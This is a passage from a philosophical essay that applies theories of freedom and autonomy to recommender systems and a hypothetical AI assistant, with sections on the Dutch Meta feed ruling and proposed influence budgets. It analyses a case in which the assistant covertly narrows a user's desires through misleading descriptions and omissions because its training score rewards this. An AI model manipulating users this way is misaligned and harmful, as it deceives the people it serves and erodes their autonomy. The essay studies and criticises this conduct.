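This time the prisoner still hates his cell. He flatters the warden every morning until the warden starts leaving the door unlocked, so he can now stay or go as he likes. By Berlin's standard, which requires both options to be open whatever he wants, he seems to have made himself free. In paraphrase, the argument runs:

1. Suppose that a person has a free choice between A and B as long as nobody would obstruct either of them.
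2. Then she is unfree if someone with power over her would obstruct A.
3. She would be free if she flattered him into leaving both options alone.
4. So she can make herself free by flattery, although he keeps all his power and can use it again whenever he likes.
5. But this is absurd, because someone who has to keep another person sweet is not free of him.
6. So the supposition in step 1 is false.

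Pettit calls the strategy "liberation by ingratiation" (reported in Moen 2023, *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*). He concludes that freedom requires not only open doors but also "no doorkeeper who can close a door—or jam it, or conceal it" with little difficulty or penalty (quoted in Hamilton 2025, *Digital Domination*).

Step 5 again appeals to intuition. The appeal may be weaker here than in the adaptation argument, because flattery lets the prisoner walk out tonight, whereas the man who learned to love his cell is still locked in.

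Pettit (2026) gives recent definitions of interference and domination in *Domination and Subordination*. Someone interferes with your choice if they remove an option, replace it with a worse one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresent it to you, or credibly threaten to do any of these. Misrepresenting an option includes manipulating how you perceive or understand it. Domination is the power to interfere more or less at will. Even a kind landlord has this power if he could evict his tenant on a whim.

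### Barry and the apple

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer hold that only prevention makes people unfree, and they think Pettit has misdescribed the flatterer. In an example of Kramer's that Moen retells, a bully named Barry won't let Ernest eat an apple until Ernest has spent some time flattering him. Ernest gains no new freedom by doing so, because he was already free to flatter Barry and then eat the apple, and he is still not free to eat it without flattering Barry.

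We can see Barry's effect on Ernest by counting combinations of actions. If Barry left him alone, Ernest would have four combinations, because he could flatter Barry or not and eat the apple or not. Barry removes one of them, eating the apple without flattering him. Carter and Kramer measure a person's overall freedom by the combinations open to him, giving each less weight the more likely other people are to prevent it. In a crude version of this measure, if Barry lets Ernest eat without flattering him on one day in five, that combination counts as 0.2, and Ernest has 3.2 combinations out of 4.

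Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, makes the general point that people under someone's domination can't combine disobeying him with any of the things his punishment would prevent. Carter claims that the liberal definition of freedom therefore implies the very judgements about unfreedom that republicans use to attack it. (In this debate, republicans are people who defend the non-domination conception, which they trace to the Roman republic. The term has nothing to do with the American party.)

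This is a good reply when the powerful person is likely to use his power. The two sides disagree more sharply when he is unlikely to use it. Kramer imagines someone strong enough to exploit everyone around him, but so retiring and so firmly unwilling to do it that there is almost no chance he will. Nobody adjusts their behaviour to please him. Kramer thinks this person hardly reduces anyone's freedom, and that a theory on which he severely curtails it distorts the situation.

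Pettit answers that a low probability removes only one of two grounds for concern. In reply to another critic, Niko Kolodny, he distinguishes two kinds of possibility. The first is that somebody may one day gain power over you, which should worry you only as much as it is likely. The second is that somebody who already exists can interfere with you if he chooses. You are then under that person's power now, which Pettit considers objectionable however unlikely that person is to use it.

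Kramer's recluse is a hard case for this answer because Kramer stipulates that his goodwill will last. Operators' goodwill is rarely so dependable. A company gets new managers, owners and revenue targets, so its restraint this year is weak evidence of how it will behave over the next five. Someone who cares only about probabilities therefore has nearly as much reason as Pettit to want checks on an operator. Moen similarly concludes that, in the case of states, reliably enforced rights would promote freedom on either account.

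*Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit's response to Carter and Kramer leads to a dilemma. One option is to concede that domination doesn't limit people's freedom when they regard it as consistent with their own best interests. That would be a serious problem for the criterion, because people could again become freer just by adapting to their situation. An assistant could stop its operator's domination from limiting Mara's freedom by convincing her that the arrangement was good for her.

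For an AI system, the difference between prevention and manipulation matters more than the case of the recluse. Unlike Barry, an assistant that lists the choir as an option every evening and gradually talks Mara out of it prevents nothing. Every combination of actions remains open to her, so her freedom on Carter and Kramer's measure is unchanged. Pettit's definition of interference can cover this case if the assistant manipulates how she understands that option.

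But Pettit also requires that an agent interfere knowingly, and a training run can produce narrowing that nobody at the company has noticed. Kramer argues that Pettit's reasons for focusing on intention support counting any human conduct that constrains people, deliberate or not. Kramer seems right, at least for operators, because otherwise a company could avoid counting as interfering with its users by not checking what its system does to them.

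### If unchecked power is everywhere

Under the heading "Unfreedom Everywhere", Kramer argues that if freedom required independence from other people's wills, nobody would be free. Government officials acting together could take away any option a citizen has, if necessary by killing her. She keeps her options because they don't want to do this, so all her options depend on their wills. Kramer directs the argument at the legal philosopher Nigel Simmonds and thinks that republicans face much the same problem.

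Thomas Simpson and Kolodny extend it to ordinary people. If everybody else ganged up on you, they would succeed, so they already seem to dominate you. The usual republican remedy is for the law to protect each person and for the people to control the state that makes the law. Simpson adds that this remedy makes the problem worse. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit summarise his objection as the claim that a people able to control the state would have dominating control over every individual in it.

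Pettit replies that a crowd that could form is not yet an agent, and that an agent has the power to interfere only if it knows it has the means. When you walk into a café full of hostile racists, they dominate you if each of them knows that the others would back him in telling you to get out. If each would join in but none knows that the others would, you are in danger of coming under their power but, in Pettit's view, not yet under it.

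He also denies that freedom requires perfect protection, arguing that people need only enough security to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Social pressure can sometimes provide that security without the law. Moen considers this standard vague and points out that a gap in protection remains. Legal protection depends on officials, whose good behaviour depends on citizens keeping watch over them, and that habit can fade.

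The reply about crowds doesn't help an operator, because an operator is an organised body that knows it can reorder Mara's list tonight. But the objection shows that an operator can't sensibly aim to have no power over her, since any assistant worth using will influence her. The workable test is whether the operator can use that influence against her without anyone else being able to detect it, stop it or penalise the operator.

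Pettit also holds that domination is clearly objectionable only when it affects basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in a given society. His examples include managing your own affairs and associating with others. One evening of comedy clips is too trivial to qualify. Whether Mara sings with other people for the next ten years is a better candidate. Pettit doesn't discuss leisure apps, however, so a republican would have to argue for including it.

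### Do platforms dominate their users?

Hamilton argues that advertising and social media algorithms dominate people even without interfering with them. In one example, a man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that advertisements won't appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. In another, a teenager changes how she treats her friends to rise in Snapchat's friendship ranking. Hamilton compares both to a slave who adjusts his behaviour to please his master.

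The comparison fits the ring example poorly, because the advertiser doesn't care about the proposal and the man is avoiding a predictable nuisance, much as he would avoid rain. A stronger example is the experiment in which researchers working with Facebook made some people's feeds more positive or more negative, and those people's own posts shifted in the same direction. In that case, somebody at the company could decide how a user's feed would affect her mood.

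Hamilton accepts that recent research has dispelled some fears about what social media algorithms do to people, but argues that their potential to influence users is enough for domination. However, if a feed can't change what people think or want, its owner has no power over either, so evidence about effects is also evidence about power. The experiment on X, which shifted users' policy priorities but not their party allegiance, suggests that this power is real but limited.

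Other writers disagree about who holds the unchecked power. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that an algorithm has no will and so can't dominate anybody. They add that automated decisions could even reduce domination by taking discretion away from moody or biased officials, provided that people can contest the results. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, its customers need some control over the bank. This view assigns the power to the operator, usually correctly.

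An assistant that pursues a goal of its own might complicate this. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably bring about some effect in varied circumstances, guided by its representation of them. He applies this test to people and to groups, such as a team of lifeguards with a set plan for each kind of emergency. A system that got Mara to watch clips on both tired and lively nights, adjusting its approach to each, might also pass. The operator would still be answerable, because it chose the score the system pursues and can change that score.

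Hamilton also mentions Marianna Capasso's account, which applies the republican conception to nudges, features of an interface that influence people's choices without removing any alternatives. Such an account fits a case that counting open options misses, where the assistant keeps the choir on the list but describes the videos a little more warmly.

### Mara's assistant and the narrowing incentive

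In the example of the four wants, the operator can change what Mara sees, and so what she comes to want, whichever action the assistant takes.

| Action | Operator's unchecked power over Mara afterwards | Does the assistant use that power against her? |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Unchanged | No |
| Open the choir | Unchanged | No, it wrote with her permission |
| Covertly end her interest in choir and Spanish | Unchanged | Yes |
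| Help her stop wanting videos, at her request | Unchanged | No, as long as she can call it off |

A criterion that measures only the operator's unchecked power therefore gives all four actions the same score. Like a count of open options, it ignores covert narrowing and permits requested narrowing. Unlike that count, it gives the assistant no credit for getting her into the choir, so it is no use for deciding what a helpful assistant should do on a given evening.

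If the criterion also forbids any use of unchecked power against her, it penalises covertly narrowing her options. Dropping singing from the list resembles the agenda-setting that Pettit counts as a way of removing options, and calling the Spanish course "the one that's always full" misrepresents an option that may well be available next year. Moving a run or a video to the top of the list is harder to classify, because a rule against manipulation has to specify which ways of influencing her are acceptable. Pettit's definition of interference mentions manipulation but doesn't specify this.

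The conception works well for interference that a user requests. Moen describes Pettit's example of a man who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice. When he begs for it that evening, she refuses. She interferes with him, but on his instructions and under his control, so she doesn't dominate him. Mara could have the same arrangement for her videos. The assistant would have to block them because she told it to, not just happen to block them when she would want it to, and stop when she gives whatever notice she set.

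The criterion doesn't depend on how Mara feels, either. Pettit holds that people can be under someone's power without knowing or minding, so making her content with the operator doesn't reduce its power over her. Kolodny's rival ideal is freedom from subordination. As Pettit describes it, subordination requires the weaker party to register the other's greater power in some way, so an assistant could satisfy a criterion built on this ideal by keeping Mara from noticing that power. The criterion also wouldn't apply to the company, because Kolodny thinks only individual people can subordinate one another.

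Supervising the company does not remove the narrowing incentive from the score that trains the assistant. If that score is still the share of Mara's desires that she can satisfy, the assistant still gains 50 points by ending her interest in the choir and Spanish. Supervision can deter the operator from narrowing users' desires only if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what the operator gains, and covert narrowing is unlikely to be caught. It does, however, reliably put other people in a position to demand a different score.

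### A system under full democratic control

To separate control from narrowing, suppose that the assistant belongs to its 1,000 users. They elect the board, can dismiss it at any time, see every ranking weight and vote on every change. They choose the share of satisfied desires as the criterion because satisfying desires seems to be an assistant's purpose. Each user starts with Mara's four wants, and the assistant begins to narrow those wants, which this criterion rewards.

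No outside company dominates anybody here. A republican can reply that the members don't control the narrowing either, since nobody proposed it or knows about it. That is fair for the first few months, but once someone publishes the figures, the members can vote to change the criterion, which the customers of a private company can't do.

But suppose that the figures come out after the assistant has already changed what 600 of the members want. Those 600 now want only running and videos, have both, and see nothing to fix. If they all vote against the motion to change the criterion, it fails by 600 to 400, even though members who still want to sing have an equal vote. The system has weakened the check on it by changing what the voters want, without breaking any rule.

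Republicans don't think majority rule is enough for freedom. Hamilton also discusses Jamie Susskind, who wants algorithms to meet the community's democratically determined moral standards. Hamilton objects that such standards may violate some members' liberty. A republican constitution for the cooperative would probably give each member rights that the other 999 couldn't vote away. Those rights could protect the 400 from further narrowing. It is less clear what they would do for the 600, who have lost two interests and don't miss them.

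Moen argues that the most robust protection against unchecked power requires citizens who are willing to spend their time watching the powerful, and that a state committed to such protection would have to encourage people to want this. An operator with the same commitment would have a reason to make Mara want to spend her evenings reading ranking reports, even if she would rather spend them with the choir.

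### What the operator has to give up

In a passage Hamilton quotes, Pettit lists three ways to reduce domination: protect the weaker party, regulate the stronger one, or give the weaker party new resources. These suggest five requirements for a system like Mara's assistant.

The most familiar check on an operator's power is the user's ability to leave. If Mara can delete the assistant tonight and lose nothing she needs, the operator has a reason to treat her well. Hamilton gives two reasons why leaving is often not enough. Some services are so built into work and communication that giving them up nearly means giving up the internet, and someone who leaves a social network still lives under the politicians its remaining users elect. Both reasons are weak for an evening assistant, especially the second. The larger problem is that a user whose wants have narrowed to what the service offers has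 little wish to leave it.

Leaving is easier if she can take her records with her, which is the purpose of data portability. But a rival assistant that receives only her June history will infer that she likes clips and runs, and will continue the narrowing. The export can help against this only if it includes what she said she wanted in January, before the old assistant had much chance to influence her.

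She also needs a way to contest the ranking. The "Not Interested" buttons that Hamilton credits with giving users some power are a start, but she can use them only on what she is shown, so they don't help when a choir disappears from the list. A better control would show her why each suggestion appeared and what the assistant has stopped suggesting, and let her overrule the assistant, perhaps with written instructions it has to follow.

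Outside auditors can check whether the assistant treats other users differently, which she can't tell from her own list. They must not need the operator's permission, because an operator that can cancel an audit when it dislikes the findings still has unchecked power.

The last requirement is that some of Mara's choices remain in effect after she makes them. If she turns off suggestions based on her past behaviour and the assistant turns them back on the next morning, the operator controls the setting even though she has the option to change it. A Dutch court has ruled on a very similar case.

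### The Digital Services Act and Bits of Freedom v Meta

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, and three of its articles concern how feeds are ranked and presented. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains how a court applied them. Article 25 prohibits dark patterns, which are designs that distort users' choices. Article 27 requires platforms to be open about their recommender systems and let users control them. Article 38 entitles users of the largest platforms to a version of the feed without profiling, meaning one that doesn't use data about the particular user to rank items. A chronological feed is one example.

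Facebook and Instagram had such a feed but did not display it prominently, and the app went back to the profiled feed after the user closed the app, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, complained to the Irish regulator with other organisations in April 2025. It then sued in Amsterdam, asking for a ruling before the Dutch election of 29 October.

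On 2 October the district court found that Meta had broken Articles 27 and 38. It reasoned that a user who has picked the feed that doesn't use profiling doesn't change her mind by opening another part of the app, and that making her choose again every time wears her down. TRT World's *Dutch court orders Meta to let users opt out of algorithmic timelines* reports that the court called the automatic reset a prohibited dark pattern. The court gave Meta two weeks to make users' choices last, even after they close the app, and to make the option easy to reach on the pages where it was hard to find. Each day of delay would cost Meta €100,000, up to a total of €5 million.

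Meta argued that any order should lapse after the election and that it would need six to twelve months to comply. The day before the election, the appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year. Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, so the Dutch voted with the old design in place. Around 4 percent of users had to wait for them until at least mid-March.

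The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, partly because Meta would have reached the old maximum so soon. At €100,000 a day, Meta would now reach the maximum after 100 days of disobedience instead of 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The judges also rejected its complaint that the small downward arrow leading to the other feed was too obscure.

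The judgment didn't settle what the Act means. By then Meta had stopped contesting the breach in the appeal, saying it would do so in full proceedings instead. The orders are provisional and apply only to users in the Netherlands, according to CNA's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. Fabbri expects that a decision for Bits of Freedom could influence the rest of the EU, while one for Meta might bring back the old design. As of July 2026, the European Commission, the main enforcer of the Act against the largest platforms, had not published an official interpretation of the relevant part of Article 27.

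In late August, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that Meta appeared to comply with all the orders, though the two sides were still discussing whether it had done so in time. Checking had taken months. Meta introduced the changes in stages and often showed different versions to different groups, so when testers saw the wrong screen they couldn't tell whether they had found a violation, a bug or an experiment. They needed help from users, lawyers, technical experts and other organisations. Few individual users could have done this checking, which supports Moen's point about how much vigilance the republican ideal demands.

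In this case, the non-domination conception captures a difference between the old and new designs that a count of options would miss. Under the old design, a Dutch user could already read a chronological feed by selecting it again at each visit, so both designs gave her the same options. But Meta used to be able to undo her choice whenever she closed the app, and now a court can fine it for doing so.

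It also shows how an operator can comply and keep some of its power. Bits of Freedom complained that people who chose the feed without profiling lost essential functions. The appeal court didn't rule on this because the group had made no claim about it. Until somebody does, a platform may be able to offer such a feed but make it unpleasant to use. In Pettit's terms that could still be interference, since penalizing an option is one way of replacing it.

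The orders also don't require changes to the profiled feed, which can keep using the same weights for everyone who stays on it. Fabbri ends by asking whether users will use the control they have gained. On Pettit's view, a secure choice makes people freer even if they never use it. But if Mara's feed has already led her to want what it shows her, she is one of the people least likely to use the switch.

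## Using the way desires are formed as the criterion

Switching to another feed does not address how the old one may have changed Mara's tastes. The autonomy-of-process conception addresses that change directly, because its test is whether she could accept the change if she knew how it came about. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a change acceptable. They wrote about people and their upbringings, not software, and their tests lead to different conclusions about Mara's assistant.

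### Desires about desires

In Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account, which is the best known, a desire is truly a person's own when she has a higher-order desire to be moved by it. Brown illustrates this with a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire, because she would rather be someone who follows her own path and paints. Frankfurt's addict is worse off. He tries to resist his craving, fails, and is a "passive bystander" to the forces that move him.

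Narrowing a user's desires at their request easily passes this test. Mara wants to stop wanting videos, so an assistant that helps her do that brings her desires into line with the higher-order desire she told it about.

Covert narrowing is harder to judge. In June Mara wants only to run and watch videos. If she still wishes she were someone who sings, her desires conflict and the narrowing fails the test. But if the assistant has also convinced her that singing never suited her, nothing conflicts and the narrowing passes. The test also applies to desires a person has, whereas narrowing takes desires away. An operator would have to ask Mara whether she is glad she no longer wants to sing, and by June she is unlikely to think of that question herself.

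*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) retells an objection from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. In her example, a woman has been raised to want to obey her husband completely. She strongly wants not to wash the dishes, but she also wants not to have such disobedient desires. If higher-order desires determine which desires are her own, she becomes more autonomous by suppressing her reluctance. Friedman thinks the reluctance is more plausibly her own. The problem is how the woman came to want obedience, and asking her whether she endorses her desires won't reveal it.

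### Whether she would have resisted

John Christman's 1991 article *Autonomy and Personal History* focuses on how a desire arose. Roughly, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must also not come from something that impairs her ability to reflect, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

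Mara's loss of interest in singing and Spanish fails this test if she would have told the assistant to stop, had she been shown in March how it was steering her away from them. It passes if she would have let the assistant continue, which seems right if she really doesn't mind being steered. The help with videos passes because she asked for it.

Christman's test covers every method the assistant might use, but it depends on what Mara would have done in a situation that never arose. An operator can avoid some of this guesswork by telling her, while she can still object, what the assistant is doing.

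### Sour grapes and character planning

Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people's preferences change, without their noticing, to fit what they believe they can get. He contrasts it with character planning, in which someone who knows her options are limited deliberately shapes her desires to suit them. He observes that adaptation usually makes people downgrade what they can't have, often further than they need to, while planners usually learn to value what they can have more highly.

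Mara's loss of interest in Spanish is a clear case of sour grapes, and the assistant reminds her how far out of reach the language is. The choir is a less clear case. If she stops wanting to sing only because nothing reminds her of singing, a belief that she can't join doesn't explain the change, so Elster's category doesn't quite cover it. Her request for help with videos is deliberate, so it counts as planning or something very close to it.

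Colburn agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy but thinks that he never explains why. Elster treats autonomous desires as whatever remains after we remove those that come from bad mechanisms, so he can't use autonomy to show that a mechanism is bad. Colburn also finds three versions of the line between adapting and planning in the book, and rejects each of them:

- Adaptation is a purely causal process. But planning has causes too.
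- Adaptation is unconscious. But so is the way people come to want food or sleep, which threatens nobody's autonomy.
- Drives shape adapted desires, while higher-order desires shape planned ones. But then Friedman's obedient wife counts as a planner, even if she came to value obedience because her society offered her little else.

### Influence that has to stay hidden

Colburn's own account starts from the idea that autonomy means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to judge, if she reflected, that what she pursues is worth pursuing, though she need never actually reflect. Her reflection must also be independent, and covert influence destroys that independence.

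Colburn calls an influence covert if it can explain a person's preference only while it stays hidden from her, not merely if she hasn't noticed it. In an example he takes from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. Someone who learns of the trick may find other reasons to want ice cream, or may come to see the desire as an unwanted craving. Either way, the trick alone no longer explains a sincere preference. The same is true of the fox, who can't go on thinking the grapes are sour once he sees that his only reason is that they are out of reach. Hunger isn't covert in this sense, because people who know why they are hungry still want to eat.

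On this account, some of the assistant's methods are probably covert, but one may not be. Calling the Spanish course "the one that's always full" would probably stop working if Mara knew the phrase was meant to make her give up, so it counts as covert. Never mentioning choirs probably counts too, since she could look for one herself once she noticed the omission. But putting a video first every night may work even if she knows about it, since many people know why their phone shows them tempting things and tap on them anyway. That part of the narrowing could pass Colburn's test even though she never asked for it.

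Narrowing what a user wants passes this test if the user asked for it, even when the method is secret. Colburn mentions someone who has failed to change himself openly and so asks an expert in covert preference change to do it. He doesn't know which techniques the expert uses, but he knows he chose to have them used. Mara could likewise ask the assistant to make the clips less appealing to her without telling her how.

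| Account | What to ask about Mara | Covert narrowing | Requested narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Does she want to be someone without these interests? | Fails only if her higher-order desires survive | Passes |
| Christman | Would she have resisted if she had watched it happen? | Fails if she would have | Passes |
| Elster | Did she adapt, without noticing, to what seemed out of reach? | Fails for Spanish, unclear for the choir | Passes |
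| Colburn | Did the change depend on her not knowing its cause? | Fails for the misleading description, may pass for the order of the list | Passes |

Of the four, Christman's test suits an operator best, because it catches unwelcome influence whether or not the influence depends on secrecy.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn hasn't shown anything wrong with preferences that arise covertly. Such preferences can be harmless. For example, Mara might love a composer because his music was playing on the happiest night of her life, while sincerely believing that she loves him for his harmonies. The assistant's case is worse because somebody who profits from the result controls the hidden cause.

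Planning a change in one's own desires isn't always safe either. David Zimmerman's *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* (2003) points out that people can compromise their autonomy by deliberately resigning themselves to oppression. In a milder case, Mara might ask an assistant to help her stop wanting to take Spanish because she thinks the college will never have room. If the assistant knows of a new class in the autumn, it should tell her before helping.

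### Asking users how they want to change

An operator can't run these tests without knowing what users think of their own desires. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that a recommender therefore has to learn these meta-preferences. For example, a user can enjoy a film but wish he didn't (a guilty pleasure), or dislike exercise and dislike that about himself.

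These attitudes differ from wishes about the future. One author dislikes mushrooms and wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. But a person with a guilty pleasure may be happy to keep it. If Mara says she feels silly about the comedy clips, the assistant shouldn't treat that as a request to wean her off them.

People also have preferences about how their preferences change. Most welcome change that comes from their own reading or experience and object when someone else engineers it. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender that can predict such a change should ask users before showing the item that would cause it, much as film classifications warn viewers. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. Someone who watched two 1970s musicals with his mother could then correct an inference that he loves them.

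This suggests that Mara's assistant should ask her in January what she would like to want more or less of, and what it may do about it. She might allow reminders and open argument but forbid it to hide things. It would need her permission for anything else, and it couldn't use a method that works only while she doesn't know about it unless she had asked for exactly that. Permission matters because people can fall for manipulation even when they know how it works, as Ashton and Franklin note.

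Even open argument needs limits. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, distinguish rational persuasion, which uses evidence and reasoning that anyone can examine, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. They concede that the line may not be sharp, for instance when someone presents only some of the facts. An assistant could truthfully tell Mara how many people drop out of evening classes but leave out how many make friends there.

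A rule like this forbids covert narrowing and allows requested narrowing, a better result than satisfaction, open options or a measure of the operator's power can give alone. But an assistant that does nothing also complies, so the operator still needs another score to reward it for getting Mara into the choir. If that score is the share of her desires that are satisfied, training will still favour any narrowing the rule fails to catch, as training did with the bookings in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

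### Explanations

Brown's case for better recommenders rests on authenticity, or being true to oneself. Authenticity includes acting on the desires one endorses and understanding oneself, and recommenders can help with self-understanding. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. These suggestions prompted her to consider her sexuality, though they didn't settle the question for her.

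The same process can mislead people. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim from a conservative family, whose feed fills with posts for conservative women. She concludes that she must be behaving like one, so she sees less of her relatives. The system may have chosen the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London where many Muslims live. If the system had displayed this reason, she might have kept seeing her family as often.

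Brown concludes that recommenders should explain their recommendations, and that the usual explanation, "users like you enjoyed this", is worthless unless it specifies what "like you" means. It could mean people who behave like Farah or people who live near her. Such explanations are still hard to produce for the most complex systems. For Mara, the most useful explanation would be about what the recommender has stopped showing her, such as "we stopped suggesting choirs in February because you skipped two".

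Brown also wants users to have more control, through surveys, a choice of feeds from outside providers, or a recommender they can talk to. But too much control can keep users from finding things they wouldn't think to request. House, for example, would probably never have asked for a sapphic playlist. Brown therefore proposes controls that also help people learn about themselves. A system might tell a user that she often reads posts popular with a certain group and ask whether she wants more of them.

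### Feeds that follow written instructions

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built a film recommender that takes instructions in ordinary language. They add one term to the usual weighted sum:

score = engagement score + w · (how well the item fits the user's request)

Suppose Mara writes "help me find people to sing with". A comedy clip scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.1 for fit with her request, while a choir notice scores 0.3 for engagement and 0.9 for fit. If the assistant ranks items by engagement plus w times fit, the notice comes first only when 0.3 + 0.9w is greater than 0.9 + 0.1w, so w must be above 0.75. With a lower weight, the assistant would take her request into account and still show her the clip first.

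A language model could judge how well each item fits, but not for millions of items every time somebody types a request. The researchers had a language model make 220,000 such judgements in advance and trained smaller models to approximate them. A new request then needs only one run of a language model, so the method is fast enough to influence which items the system considers, as well as the order of the last few hundred.

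Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films, spent eight minutes with this system and eight minutes with another that offered only filters for genre and decade. They rated both on a seven-point scale.

| | Written requests and filters | Filters only |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of control | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Ease of expressing preferences | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 5.7 | 4.9 |
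| Effort | 3.6 | 3.4 |

The difference in effort wasn't statistically significant, and neither was the difference in how many films people marked as interesting (16 percent with written requests and 14 percent without). Films that participants had already seen fell from 15 to 5 percent of recommendations. One participant started with a detailed request and then made it vaguer because she didn't want to get exactly what she had asked for. Her choice suggests that control and discovery can coexist.

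The participants were film enthusiasts in a single half-hour session, so the study can't show whether written instructions protect anyone's tastes over months. The researchers also set the trade-off at 0.995, which appears to give the request nearly all the weight. A commercial platform that set the trade-off to protect engagement might give users much less control.

### An influence budget

Written instructions cover only what users think to mention. Kanwal and Tran propose limiting the total influence as well. They compare the preferences a user would be expected to have with the system to those she would have under a baseline, and call the distance between them at time t Δ(t). The operator then sets two limits:

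Δ(t) < cap, at every step

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ budget

A simple measure of distance is the share of Mara's interest that goes to videos. Suppose this share starts at 25 percent and would have gradually risen to 35 percent during a tiring spring even without the assistant. The operator sets a cap of 10 points and a budget of 30.

| Month | With the assistant | Baseline | Gap | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
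| January | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| February | 31% | 27% | 4 | 4 |
| March | 37% | 29% | 8 | 12 |
| April | 43% | 31% | 12 | 24 |
| May | 49% | 33% | 16 | 40 |
| June | 55% | 35% | 20 | 60 |

The assistant exceeds the cap in April and the budget in May. By June, her interest in videos has risen by 30 points, but the gap is only 20 points because her interest would have risen by 10 anyway.

The cap limits how far Mara is from the baseline, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed. An assistant could therefore move her 9 points overnight and comply. The total also keeps growing for as long as a gap lasts. If the assistant gets Mara interested in pottery and creates a permanent gap of 4 points, the total reaches 32 in the eighth month and exceeds the budget. A three-month binge with a gap of 9 points adds up to only 27. An operator who wants to count each shift once could add up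 the monthly increases in the gap instead. The pottery would then add 4 points in total, while the narrowing in the table would still add 4 points every month.

Comparing expected preferences can also hide influence. If an assistant is equally likely to push Mara's interest in videos down to 5 percent or up to 45 percent, the average is 25 percent, the same as a constant baseline of 25 percent. The operator should compare the whole range of outcomes, not only the averages.

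The budget also applies whether or not Mara wanted the change. Ending her interest in videos at her request would create a gap of at least 25 points and exceed the cap. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline without intervention is inadequate for cases such as addiction. An operator therefore has to exempt changes that users ask for.

Kanwal and Tran combine the budget with four other constraints. The first forbids a system from making users' factual beliefs less accurate on average, where those beliefs shape what they want. This would count against a misleading description of the Spanish course. The second requires the system to preserve more of a person's options when it is less certain about her preferences. The other two are easier to satisfy by narrowing what a person wants. The system must limit conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, but once Mara no longer thinks of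 herself as a singer, the clips cause no such conflict. She must also approve of how things went, judged by her final preferences, and by June she has no complaints.

### When the approval is part of the change

*Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) gives a clear example of this problem. Suppose a man is firmly opposed to adopting a child because friends and volunteer work matter more to him. His government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make him adopt. He comes to love the child so much that, when officials reveal what they did, he says he is glad they did it. The government's campaign therefore passes the test proposed by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that a nudge is acceptable if the people it influences approve of it afterwards.

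An experiment that asked people afterwards whether they regretted an influence could go wrong in the same way. Higher-order desires offer little protection against this because, as Pettigrew points out, they often change together with first-order desires. The new father, for example, now also wants to be someone who puts his child first.

Asking only whether people would have approved of a change beforehand is too strict a test. Many contented parents wouldn't have approved, before they had children, of the priorities they have now, so their love for their children would fail the test even when nobody manipulated them.

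Asking people beforehand which methods they accept works better than asking which outcomes they accept. A person who doesn't want a child can still accept that an honest talk with a friend might change his mind, and he can reject subliminal messages whatever their purpose. Mara only has to say in January how the assistant may try to interest her in pottery, without predicting whether she'll love it.

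Views about methods can change too. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could first change people's higher-order preferences and then change the rest with their approval. They think higher-order preferences are harder to change, because a nearby burger bar changes what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy. That is plausible for one lunch, but nobody knows whether it holds for an assistant that talks to her every evening for years. The operator should keep the January answers and require much more than a "yes" in June before relaxing them.

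### Where the questions stop

If a desire needs the approval of a higher-order desire, that one seems to need approval as well, and so on without end. Frankfurt answers that people can stop the series by identifying wholeheartedly with a desire. Critics find this idea vague, and Colburn asks why higher-order desires should have any authority. Colburn's own account avoids the series because it concerns how a commitment came about, whatever its level.

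Christman's version raises a similar question about whether the person acquired her way of reflecting in an acceptable manner. Nobody can trace that back through a whole childhood. But an operator only has to show that its own system did nothing Mara would have rejected, not that she is fully autonomous, and the system took a finite number of actions.

### Which baseline

An influence budget is useful only if its baseline is well chosen, and Kanwal and Tran don't settle on one. They suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. In Mara's case, the June gap is 20 points if the alternative is no assistant. If the alternative is the video app she would otherwise have opened, which might have taken her to 50 percent, the gap is 5 points and the assistant easily passes. An operator that chooses the baseline after seeing the data can nearly always find one that makes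 the assistant's influence look small.

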